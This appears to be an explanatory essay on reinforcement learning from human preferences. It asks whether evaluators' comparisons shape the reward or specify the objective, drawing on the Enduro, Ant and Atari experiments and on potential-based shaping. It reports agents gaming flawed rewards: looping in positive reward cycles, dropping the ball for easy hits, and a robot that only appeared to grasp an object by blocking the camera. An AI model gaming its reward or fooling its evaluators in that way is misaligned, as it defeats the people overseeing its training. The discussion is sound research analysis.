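# When human feedback works as reward shaping rather than specification of the objective

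## Rewards, objectives and shaping

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that arrives after each action, such as the points just scored in a video game. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule for calculating the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Christiano and colleagues had people judge samples of the agent's behaviour, fitted a reward function to those judgments, and trained the agent on the fitted function.

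Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train agents on games and simulated robot tasks that have a score, but hid the score from the agents. They hoped these agents would do nearly as well as agents trained on the score. Mostly the human-taught agents came close or fell short, but in the driving game Enduro the human-taught agent scored higher than the comparison agent trained on the score. The researchers attributed this to people rewarding any progress towards overtaking other cars, which they said made the task easier to learn.

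The ground-truth reward is the function that ultimately measures success, such as a game's score. The learned reward is a function fitted to evaluators' judgments. The evaluators are people or, in later work, models. Puzzlingly, training on the learned reward can produce more ground-truth reward than training on the ground-truth reward itself.

### Policies, returns and values

A reinforcement learning problem unfolds in steps. At each step the agent observes the state s of its surroundings and takes an action a; the surroundings move to a new state s′, and a reward comes back. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards to come, in which each later reward shrinks by a further factor of the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1:

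return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step and as 0.81 if it comes two steps after that.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better it is than following the policy from s. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and V* and Q* denote its values. When advantages are computed from V* and Q*, optimal actions have an advantage of 0 and all other actions have a negative advantage.

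These definitions fix what the agent should end up doing, but not how it discovers this. A reward is sparse when it is zero at nearly every step. A new agent acts more or less at random, so it may never come across a nonzero reward. Suppose the agent is rewarded only if it chooses correctly between two actions twenty times in a row. A random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until it does, every return is zero and no action looks better than any other. Enduro has a mild form of this problem, since a car steered at random seldom passes another car.

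Even when a signal arrives, it can be hard to use. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a simulated bicycle, describes an agent that turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way and back again, then gets a punishment because the bicycle has fallen over. The punishment doesn't indicate which turn caused the fall. With this punishment as their only feedback, Randløv's agents needed about 500 falls on average before they could balance.

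Animal trainers can teach a task by rewarding steps toward it, a method psychologists call shaping. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers from a closet. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then only for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. In reinforcement learning, shaping means giving extra reward for progress or intermediate steps to make the objective easier to learn.

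### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Before asking whether evaluators shape, it helps to see exactly what their judgments do. In the method of Christiano and colleagues an evaluator watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. The evaluator may also call a tie, or decline to compare the clips, in which case the pair is dropped. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a learned reward to every step. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of those rewards over the first and the second clip; such a sum is the clip's partial return. The model's predicted probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1 is

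P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. If the first clip's rewards add up to 2 and the second's to 1, the predicted probability is about 0.73. Training then adjusts the network to minimise the loss

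loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 preferred to 2) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred to 1) ],

where the sum runs over all the recorded comparisons. For each comparison μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the evaluator chose the first clip, the other way round if the second, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, a vote for the first clip costs 0.31 and a vote for the second costs 1.31, so a surprising vote pulls harder on the network. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people go on making slips even when one clip is far better than the other. All this runs in a loop: the agent trains on the current learned reward, its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the new judgments update the reward.

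The comparisons don't fully determine the reward. When the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both sums equally and leaves the predictions unchanged, so the researchers normalized the learned reward to average zero. The formula also has no term for why an evaluator prefers a clip. The evaluator may prefer it because the agent scored, or because the agent was getting into a good position to score later, but both preferences enter the loss in the same way and are learned as reward.

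### A bonus for progress and a bicycle that rode in circles

Rewarding an agent for getting into a good position can fail, as a small example shows. An agent moves along a corridor of cells with a goal at one end. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step towards the goal.

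An agent in the cell next to the goal gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 if it finishes. If it steps back instead, it gets nothing for that step but earns 0.5 for stepping forward again, and it can repeat this for ever. The discounted return from stepping back and forth is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 0.5 + … = 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37, so the best policy under the new reward never enters the goal. A loop like this, which collects net reward for ever without completing the task, is called a positive reward cycle.

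A bonus below about 0.27 per step would have been harmless, because finishing would still have earned more. But the threshold depends on the discount, and at γ = 0.99 it drops to about 0.02, because an endless stream of small rewards is then worth much more. Parr gives a similar case of a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. Parr thinks balancing the size of the two rewards might fix this, but is tricky in practice.

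The best-known real case again involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) went on from balancing to the harder problem of riding to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On a circle the agent spends half its time approaching the goal, which is rewarded, and half its time retreating, which is not punished. The learning algorithm had found a good policy for the reward it was given.

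### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's designers left out the other half of the account, and putting it back gives a general remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for changes in that score. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that adding F to the original reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, whatever function Φ is.

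The proof is short. Add up the discounted extra rewards over three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term goes to zero as T grows. The total extra reward is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Single steps in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but shaping gives no policy an advantage over another for looping. As Klassen points out, the shift applies to every policy, not only the best, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

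*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions for the argument. The potential must be bounded and the discount below 1, or the leftover term may not vanish. If episodes end, the final states should have a potential of zero. Otherwise an agent choosing between two endings would collect a bonus for picking the one with the higher potential. The potential should also stay fixed during training, although Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change, provided that the shaping reward for each step uses the potential of the state the agent leaves, as it stands when the agent leaves, and the potential of the next state, as it stands when the agent arrives.

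Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may make a worse policy optimal, unless more is known about the task. This condition matters because a plain bonus of 0.2 per step does no harm in the corridor, even though no potential generates it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising, for a given task, all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

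In the corridor example, let Φ be the optimal value V*. The cell next to the goal has a value of 1, the one behind it 0.9, the next 0.81 and so on. The goal has a value of 0 because the episode ends there. From the cell next to the goal, finishing gives a shaped reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. Stepping back gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and returning gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Repeating this loop forever gives a reward of −0.19 on every second step, for a discounted total of −1.

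| Reward used in training | Return from finishing | Return from looping for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 1 | 0 |
| Goal plus 0.5 for each step towards it | 1.5 | about 2.37 |
| Goal plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V* | 0 | −1 |

Finishing beats looping by exactly 1 in the first row and in the last, as the theorem requires.

With shaping, the agent finds out sooner whether a step was right. Under the original reward, right and wrong steps far from the goal both bring 0, and the difference shows only much later. In the last row, every right step brings 0 and every wrong step brings a negative reward immediately. These numbers are the optimal advantages of the actions. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s) if the action's outcome is certain, and equals it on average if the outcome is random. An agent with this reward can therefore behave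 optimally by always taking the step with the highest immediate reward.

Anyone who already had V* would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of it can help, and Ng and colleagues showed how to build one. In a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that number as the potential. For a grid with numbered flags to collect in order, they based the potential on the share of flags left. A bad estimate can slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr notes, but it can't change which policy is best. For agents that keep their value estimates in a table, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping amounts to starting those estimates at the potential Φ instead of at zero.

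None of this guarantees that shaping by human evaluators is safe. The theorem covers a reward added to an original reward that remains in place, whereas the learned reward of Christiano and colleagues replaces the ground-truth reward. Bahrpeyma accordingly puts learning from human feedback in a separate class, reward replacement, for which invariance isn't defined unless someone constructs an explicit link to the original task. Evaluators who reward progress might happen to subtract that reward when the agent retreats, as a potential would, or they might leave retreat unpenalized, as the designers of the bicycle task did.

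### The best reward for a limited learner

The theorem concerns the policy a perfect learner would eventually reach. Real learners stop well short of that, and a reward that changes the optimal policy may still give them better results than the true reward.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes two functions that usually share one name. The first, called fitness by analogy with evolution, measures how well the agent has done. The second is the reward the agent learns from. For a given agent and range of environments, the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness over the agent's lifetime, and it need not resemble fitness.

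In the main experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, the best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Drinking therefore raised a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, even though it was not part of the objective. Many reward functions beat the best one based on fitness alone, and all of them included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because if the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

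The thirst penalty is another form of shaping, and the failure here is a milder version of the one in the bicycle example. A perfect planner would not have needed the penalty, since it could work out from the fitness alone that it must drink in order to eat.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit of an added reward depends on the learner. Their agent hunted worms at the ends of three short corridors and could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When no worm was within that distance, the objective gave it no guidance. They added a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current cell, which made it explore systematically. The added reward made no difference at a planning depth of zero, because the agent didn't plan at all, or at depths of eight and above, because the agent could foresee eating a worm from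 anywhere. At depths in between it helped a lot, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

In a second experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. Trained on the true objective, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, while an agent that moved at random ate 0.0060, so training on the true objective can be much worse than not training at all. With the added reward, the agent ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that also kept track of where it had already looked.

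The experiments used very small environments, and an automatic search found the rewards by trying many candidates and scoring each one against the objective. Human evaluators have no such search. The results show that limited learners can learn better from some other rewards than from the objective itself, but not that people will find those rewards by instinct. The narrow range of useful thirst penalties is a reason for some doubt that they will.

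### Two readings of human feedback

An evaluator's judgment can be read as specification or as shaping. A specification states what the system should achieve, and people who hope to hand over a goal they could not program are relying on this reading. Randløv makes the case for it in the article on the bicycle. The trainer need only say which states are good and which to avoid, without knowing how to act, so an agent can learn to do things that its trainer cannot. If the judgment is read as shaping, it is partly a statement about how to reach the goal.

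Two clips from the corridor show the difference. Both take place three or four cells from the goal; in one the agent steps forward, in the other it steps back. Neither contains any ground-truth reward, so their partial returns are both zero, and a program that compared them by score would call a tie. Most people would pick the step forward. On the specification reading that vote is an error, since it credits the clip with points that nobody scored. On the shaping reading it is a correct report that one step was better than the other, something close to an advantage. (A later proposal has evaluators judging clips by regret, which is how far the decisions in them fall short of the best possible ones.)

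The two readings of feedback, as specification and as shaping, lead to different predictions when the learned reward differs from the objective. If feedback is specification, any difference is a loss. Training on the ground-truth reward should give the best performance, and more accurate labels should always bring the agent closer to it. If feedback is shaping, some of the difference may make the learned reward more useful. Human-taught agents can then outscore agents trained on the objective, especially where reward is sparse and the learner explores badly. Their lead should shrink as the learner gets stronger, as it did for Sorg's agents when they planned further ahead. The failures should also differ. An agent whose evaluators misstated the goal will pursue the wrong thing, while one whose evaluators rewarded progress too much will tend to get stuck on the way, repeating the steps that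 earned approval.

The same set of labels can both specify the objective and shape the reward, since an evaluator may favor results in one comparison and signs of progress in the next. An experiment can partly separate these roles by training one agent on the ground-truth reward, another of the same kind on human comparisons, and a third on synthetic labels, which are comparisons a program generates from the ground-truth reward. Synthetic labels go through the same fitting procedure as human ones but contain no human opinion about progress. If human labels only specify the objective, the agent trained on them can at best match the one trained on synthetic labels. If it does better, by more than the chance variation between training runs, the evaluators have added something that the ground-truth reward did not contain.

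## Enduro and the simulated ant: human labels beat the true reward

In deep reinforcement learning, the claim that human feedback can teach an agent better than the true objective goes back to Christiano and colleagues. They had not set out to show this, but remarked in passing that human feedback "might provide a better-shaped reward". OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), goes further and says that feedback sometimes works better because "the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward".

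That sentence combines three findings with different causes. In Enduro, an agent that learned from human labels outscored one that learned from the game's score. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked better than synthetic ones. On the robot tasks in general, synthetic labels, which involved no human judgment, worked slightly better than the true reward. Only the Enduro finding is good evidence about what evaluators do unprompted.

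### The design

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Some agents trained directly on the ground-truth reward. Others trained on synthetic labels, and a third set on the judgments of contractors, who read a short description of the task and then spent three to five seconds on each comparison. People supplied 700 labels for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game, which took them between half an hour and five hours. (On two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers did the labelling because time was short.)

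Christiano and colleagues also removed ways for the agent to learn the goal without the labels. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and the speedometer in Enduro. Ending an episode whenever the robot falls over would give the agent information about the goal, so they replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They dropped the usual penalty for large torques because a person watching a video can't see torque. The "true reward" on the robot tasks is therefore a modified version of the standard one.

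The main weakness is that every human-label curve is a single run, while the curves for the other agents average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Training on learned rewards also tended to be less stable than training on the true reward, so a small lead for human labels could easily be luck.

### Enduro: progress that the score ignores

In Enduro, the player must overtake 200 cars on the first day of the race and 300 on each later day, or the game ends, according to *Enduro*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the research version of the game. The baseline learner was A2C, a variant of A3C, which improves a policy directly while estimating the values of states. Random steering seldom takes the car past another, so A3C has little to learn from.

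The agents trained on synthetic labels had the same trouble. Comparing them with the human-taught agent matters more than the comparison with the baseline, because they differed from the human-taught agent mainly in who judged the clips. As in the corridor, a person can prefer the clip in which the car gains on the one ahead, while the program can only rate the two clips as equal.

If the contractors shaped the reward by crediting progress, nobody had told them to. Their guide to Enduro read "pass as many cars as you can, and don't get passed by cars". Under the general instructions, they were to pick the clip in which better things happen, disregard how the agent got into its situation, and "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip". Taken strictly, this comes close to judging by results, though a viewer can also witness the agent gaining on a car. The contractors had to play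 the game for five minutes before they started, which was probably enough to learn what comes before an overtake.

There is little evidence that the labellers rewarded progress. Christiano and colleagues assert that they did, but don't report how many labels fit that description. The idea is plausible, and one of the paper's peer reviewers similarly suspected that people judge by value "or something like it" instead of by reward. Later work on regret builds a model of labelling on a related idea.

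Beating A3C at Enduro is not very impressive, because A3C was unusually bad at this game. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, lists its Enduro score as about −82. In the same table, DQN, an older algorithm that learns the values of actions, scores 476, and an improved relative of DQN scores 2,077. Those tests began from positions in human play, so the scores aren't exactly comparable with those in other papers. But *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), published a month after the human-feedback paper, shows the same pattern. A2C averaged 0.0 on Enduro over three runs, while the new algorithm, PPO, averaged 758. PPO is a close relative of A2C, used the same network architecture, and learned only from the game's score.

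*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post on the work, calls the human-taught agent's results "superhuman", which compares them with human players, not other algorithms. Christiano and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of DQN, which trained on the game score. So the score was learnable, and human labels made up for one learner's poor exploration, as the shaping reading predicts.

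The weak baseline makes the single run less worrying, because if score-trained agents of this kind hardly ever learn to pass cars, one human-taught agent that reaches DQN's level is unlikely to be a fluke. But we can't infer from this how often a second group of contractors would succeed. An independent reproduction of the system, *learning from human preferences*, lists among its milestones an agent that learned from human labels to stay alongside other cars in Enduro, but not the overtaking result. Staying alongside other cars was a separate 2017 experiment, with a goal different from the game's own.

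If human labels helped by making up for poor exploration, they should help less when the agent doesn't need to explore. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a benchmark with labels from about 100 crowd workers, allows a rough check because its agents learned from recordings of earlier play. On Enduro, the average score over three runs was 197 with the true reward, 192 with crowd labels and 190 with synthetic labels, with standard deviations between 5 and 8. The human advantage had almost disappeared, but I count this as only mild support for the exploration explanation because the learning algorithm and the labelers had also changed.

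A car that earns reward for closing in on others might learn to close in, drop back and close in again, like the agent in the corridor that never enters the goal. Christiano and colleagues don't report this happening in Enduro. This may be because labelers compare clips with each other, so once every clip shows the car gaining on traffic, only overtaking separates a better clip from a worse one. The Atari reward model also trained on just the latest 3,000 labels, so early labels that favored merely approaching other cars eventually dropped out of the data. Similarly, the dog trainer in Parr's example stops rewarding the dog just for entering the closet. No experiment in the paper isolates this effect in Enduro.

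A test in Pong shows what can happen without fresh labels. When Christiano and colleagues collected synthetic labels only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. A program had made the labels, so a human preference for long rallies can't be the cause. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent kept maximising that part.

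### Ant: the researchers wrote the shaping

The Ant robot has a torso and four legs and is supposed to move to the right. Christiano and colleagues report that human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones on this task, "apparently because we asked humans to prefer trajectories where the robot was 'standing upright'". The first priority in the instructions was for the robot to be upright or, failing that, for its centre to be as high as possible. Speed to the right was a tiebreaker, used only when both robots were upright or neither was.

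The ground-truth reward already had a similar bonus. In the current version of the task, documented in Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the robot earns 1 point per step while its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus some penalties. The bonus depends on the torso's height, not on which way up the robot is.

In a hypothetical pair of clips, one shows the robot standing upright and creeping forward at 0.2 metres per second. The other shows it lying on its back and sliding forward at 0.5, with its torso just high enough to collect the bonus. Leaving out the costs, the first earns 1.2 points per step and the second 1.5, so a program comparing totals under the current reward would choose the robot on its back. A contractor following the instructions would choose the one standing up. The contractor's vote is a less accurate guide to the reward but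 probably better for teaching, since a robot that stays on its feet has a chance of learning to walk. Staying upright helps here much as drinking helped the hungry agent of Singh and colleagues.

In this case, though, the contractors followed the instructions. The researchers worked out that standing should come before speed, and a program could have applied the same rule. OpenAI's claim that the human shaped the reward better is true of Ant only if "the human" means whoever wrote the instructions.

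The instructions for two other robots, Hopper and Walker, also mentioned height, but only as a tiebreaker after movement to the right. Christiano and colleagues report no advantage for human labels on either. The priority an instruction gives the intermediate step may matter a good deal, although this is a guess because each task had a single human run. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that try to change how people label by giving them extra information, training them or rewording the question.

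### Synthetic labels: a lead with no human involved

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, and 1,400 labels gave slightly better results than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest it may be because the fitted reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

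This could happen because a label covers a whole clip, 15 to 60 steps long on these tasks, and doesn't mark the steps that earned the reward. Suppose a robot gathers its legs under it and then lunges forward. The program prefers the clip because of the lunge, but the clip also includes the gathering. With limited labels, the network may assign some of the reward to the gathering. The agent is then rewarded for gathering its legs before it has learned to lunge, so the fitting procedure has unintentionally shaped the reward.

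Another peer reviewer argued that synthetic labels should do strictly worse than the true reward, because they contain only a coarser version of it. The reviewer called the result "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The worm-hunting agents of Sorg and colleagues show that this objection does not always hold, but there are good reasons to doubt the explanation in this case.

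The robot rewards are functions of distances, positions and velocities, so the agent already gets useful feedback at nearly every step, and shaping has less to add than in Enduro. The comparison may also have been uneven. Christiano and colleagues describe adding a bonus for random variation in the agent's actions when it learned from the reward model, to keep it exploring while the reward changed. If the baseline agents did not receive this bonus, it could explain some of the lead.

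Another of their experiments also counts against smoothing as a general benefit. They fitted the reward model to each clip's actual total reward instead of to comparisons. This should spread credit across a clip in the same way, yet it worked much worse on the robot tasks. They attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes totals hard to predict. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that other effects of the fitting can easily outweigh the benefit of smoothing.

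Small leads on these tasks are also hard to establish. *ResponseRank* (2025) compared two ways of fitting rewards to synthetic labels on three similar robot tasks and a driving task. With five runs per configuration, the differences often fell within the confidence interval. Christiano and colleagues also averaged five runs and claim only a slight advantage.

Even a solid lead wouldn't show that the finished reward model was a better reward than the true one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues trained agents and reward models together on synthetic labels, then froze each reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a running task, giving the original agent more training between rounds of labelling raised its own score but lowered the scores of the new agents. They suspect that the labelled clips had become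 too concentrated on good behaviour, so the reward model gave poor guidance to a beginner. They consider a reward that works only for its original agent to be at most a helpful bias in learning a policy. The agents that beat the true reward in 2017, including the Enduro agent, may likewise have gained from the succession of changing rewards rather than from any single well-shaped function.

### Where human labels did no better, or worse

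Human labels rarely beat synthetic ones. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well as an equal number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On the robot tasks other than Ant, they ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels fell short because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates, which put too many labels in one stretch of training.

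The clearest failure was Qbert, a game about changing the colour of blocks by jumping on them. With human labels the agent never got past the first level, while with synthetic labels it eventually came close to the agent trained on the score. The researchers think short clips of Qbert may be confusing to watch. Leike and colleagues add that the system "failed to work at all" on Breakout. Evaluators who reward what looks like progress can also reward behaviour that only looks successful. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to, by putting its gripper between the object and the camera.

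*Uni-RLHF* reports the opposite result for Qbert, where agents scored about 11,300 points with crowd labels, 8,200 with synthetic labels and 11,000 with the true reward. The crowd workers saw five examples annotated by experts, and the researchers discarded labels from people who did badly on a check set, which may have helped. Crowd labels also clearly beat synthetic ones in Breakout, but not the true reward. Better exploration can't explain either lead, because the agents learned from recordings. On the benchmark's simulated running and walking tasks, with the same algorithm and type of reward model, agents scored 73 with crowd labels and 74 with synthetic labels on a normalized scale, compared with 82 with the true reward.

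Enduro is therefore the 2017 result from which we learn most about evaluators. It is fair evidence that people will reward progress without being asked to, and that this can make up for a learner's poor exploration. It can't show that people's sense of progress is generally reliable, or that a better learner would gain from it. A program that rewarded closing the distance to the next car would have been a useful control, since it might have done as well as the contractors. A stronger learner would have been another. In the follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an agent that also learned from demonstrations scored 1,930 on Enduro with the true reward and 1,200 with a reward fitted to synthetic labels.

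## Nine Atari games: when human shaping misled the agent

In 2018, three of the researchers behind the Enduro result helped repeat the experiment on nine Atari games with a different learning algorithm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues again compared human labels with synthetic ones. Human labels did better in only one game, Beamrider. They did about as well in most of the others and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers blame these failures largely on evaluators trying to shape the reward, which seemed to help in Enduro.

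### Adding demonstrations

The reward model worked much as it had in 2017. Contractors compared clips 1.7 seconds long, and the full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start and the rest at a falling rate during training. The learner was DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, built by adding recordings of expert play to DQN. In each recorded state s, where the expert took action a_E, DQfD adds the loss

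loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where m(a) is zero for the expert's action and a fixed margin for every other action. Ibarz and colleagues used a margin of 1. If the agent values the expert's action at 2 and the best alternative at 1.5, the loss is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and it reaches zero only when the expert's action leads by 1. The recordings stay in the agent's memory permanently, so this pull towards the expert lasts throughout training.

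Human labels have less to add when the agent also has demonstrations. In Enduro, the labels seemed to make up for poor exploration, but demonstrations also show the agent where to go. That guidance can matter a great deal. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents with synthetic labels and no demonstrations made no progress. Every agent with human labels also had demonstrations, so we can't tell from the experiment whether human labels alone would have been enough for an agent to make progress in these games.

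### Enduro with a different learner

The researchers trained agents on synthetic labels without demonstrations and compared them with the A3C agents that Christiano and colleagues had trained on synthetic labels. The scores are approximate.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
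| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

In Enduro, DQN scored about 1,600 with labels that contained no human opinion about progress. This supports the view that the 2017 contractors made up for a weakness of A3C.

The comparison is imperfect because the number of labels and details of the reward model also changed. DQN also isn't simply the stronger learner, since A3C did much better in Beamrider. But Ibarz and colleagues say that Enduro awards points at a rate proportional to the car's speed. An agent that can already drive fast therefore gets frequent feedback, and A3C probably failed because it seldom drove fast enough.

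### When a learned reward beat the true one

In two games, DQfD scored higher with a learned reward than with the true reward (19 against 11 in Pong, and 52,000 against 42,500 in Private Eye). In the other seven, it scored higher with the true reward, sometimes by a wide margin (106,000 against 35,000 in Hero, and 12,400 against 500 in Seaquest). The researchers warn that the comparison is uneven because their labels covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. The two higher scores with the learned reward look more impressive given how few steps were labeled.

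They are still poor evidence for human shaping, since a program made all the labels. The true-reward scores also appear to come from the runs of Hester and colleagues, whose settings differed in ways that could affect the scores. For example, their agents learned from ten-step returns, while the 2018 agents used three-step returns.

Another probable reason the learned reward won in Private Eye is that it included the example of an expert who averaged about 72,400 points. The learned rewards in this comparison included automatic labels, which a program made by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and always preferring the demonstration. Without these labels, adding preferences made the agent do much worse in this game than plain imitation did.

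Automatic labels hurt the agent's performance in Breakout. The expert averaged only 38 points and never used the game's best strategy, tunnelling through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces behind it. Automatic labels favour whatever resembles the expert's play, and tunnelling presumably doesn't. Demonstrations also lowered scores in Enduro, where the expert averaged 641 and the agents easily did better. When the researchers phased out the imitation loss, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

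Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, was somewhat surprised that the method favours demonstrations over comparisons when the two conflict, since people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing. Shah suggests detecting such conflicts and trusting the comparisons.

### What the evaluators rewarded

In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer moves through rooms full of traps, and points are rare. The evaluators punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

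This could happen when an annotator compares a clip of the explorer standing still with one of it climbing towards a key and dying. Neither clip scores any points, but preferring the first is reasonable because dying usually means fewer points later. If most clips of the agent trying something end in death, though, the reward model will learn to give a higher reward for standing still than for trying.

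A penalty for dying isn't necessarily harmful, and the synthetic labels in this game included a penalty for the end of the game. But the size of the penalty matters, as it did for Singh and colleagues' thirsty agents, and comparisons convey size poorly. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100.

The 2018 contractors may also have been following their instructions, which were like those of Christiano and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues' instructions described a clip showing the agent die as "definitely bad".

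In Pong and Breakout, the evaluators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. This makes sense early in training, since an agent that can't hit the ball can't score. But after the agent misses, the game serves a new ball, which can be easy to hit. Under the learned reward, the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get that easy hit. A potential that rises when the agent hits the ball and falls when it loses the ball would have prevented this, because the loss would have cancelled the gain. The evaluators' votes evidently did not penalize losing the ball enough.

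The 2017 Breakout guide may have encouraged this, because it lists hitting the ball ahead of breaking blocks. The Pong guide mentions only getting the ball past the opponent and not letting it past your own paddle. If the 2018 contractors used the same guides, those who judged Pong came up with that priority themselves.

The third distortion concerns exploration. When the researchers analysed the labels, they found that the human evaluator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. They connect this with *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which notes that treating human feedback as reward often creates positive reward cycles.

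One likely cause is that the reward model's input is only four consecutive frames. Whether a move counts as exploration depends on where the agent has already been. An evaluator may reward the explorer for heading towards an unfamiliar door, but the model can only learn that heading towards that door is good, so it will give the same reward on the hundredth approach as on the first. The exploration bonus of Sorg and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking the agent's recent actions.

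Ibarz and colleagues don't say how many labels favoured exploration or how many games had reward pits. They also didn't train an agent without those labels to see whether the pits disappeared. Of the three games they chose for being hard to explore, Montezuma's Revenge was the only one where the agent did clearly worse with human labels than with synthetic ones.

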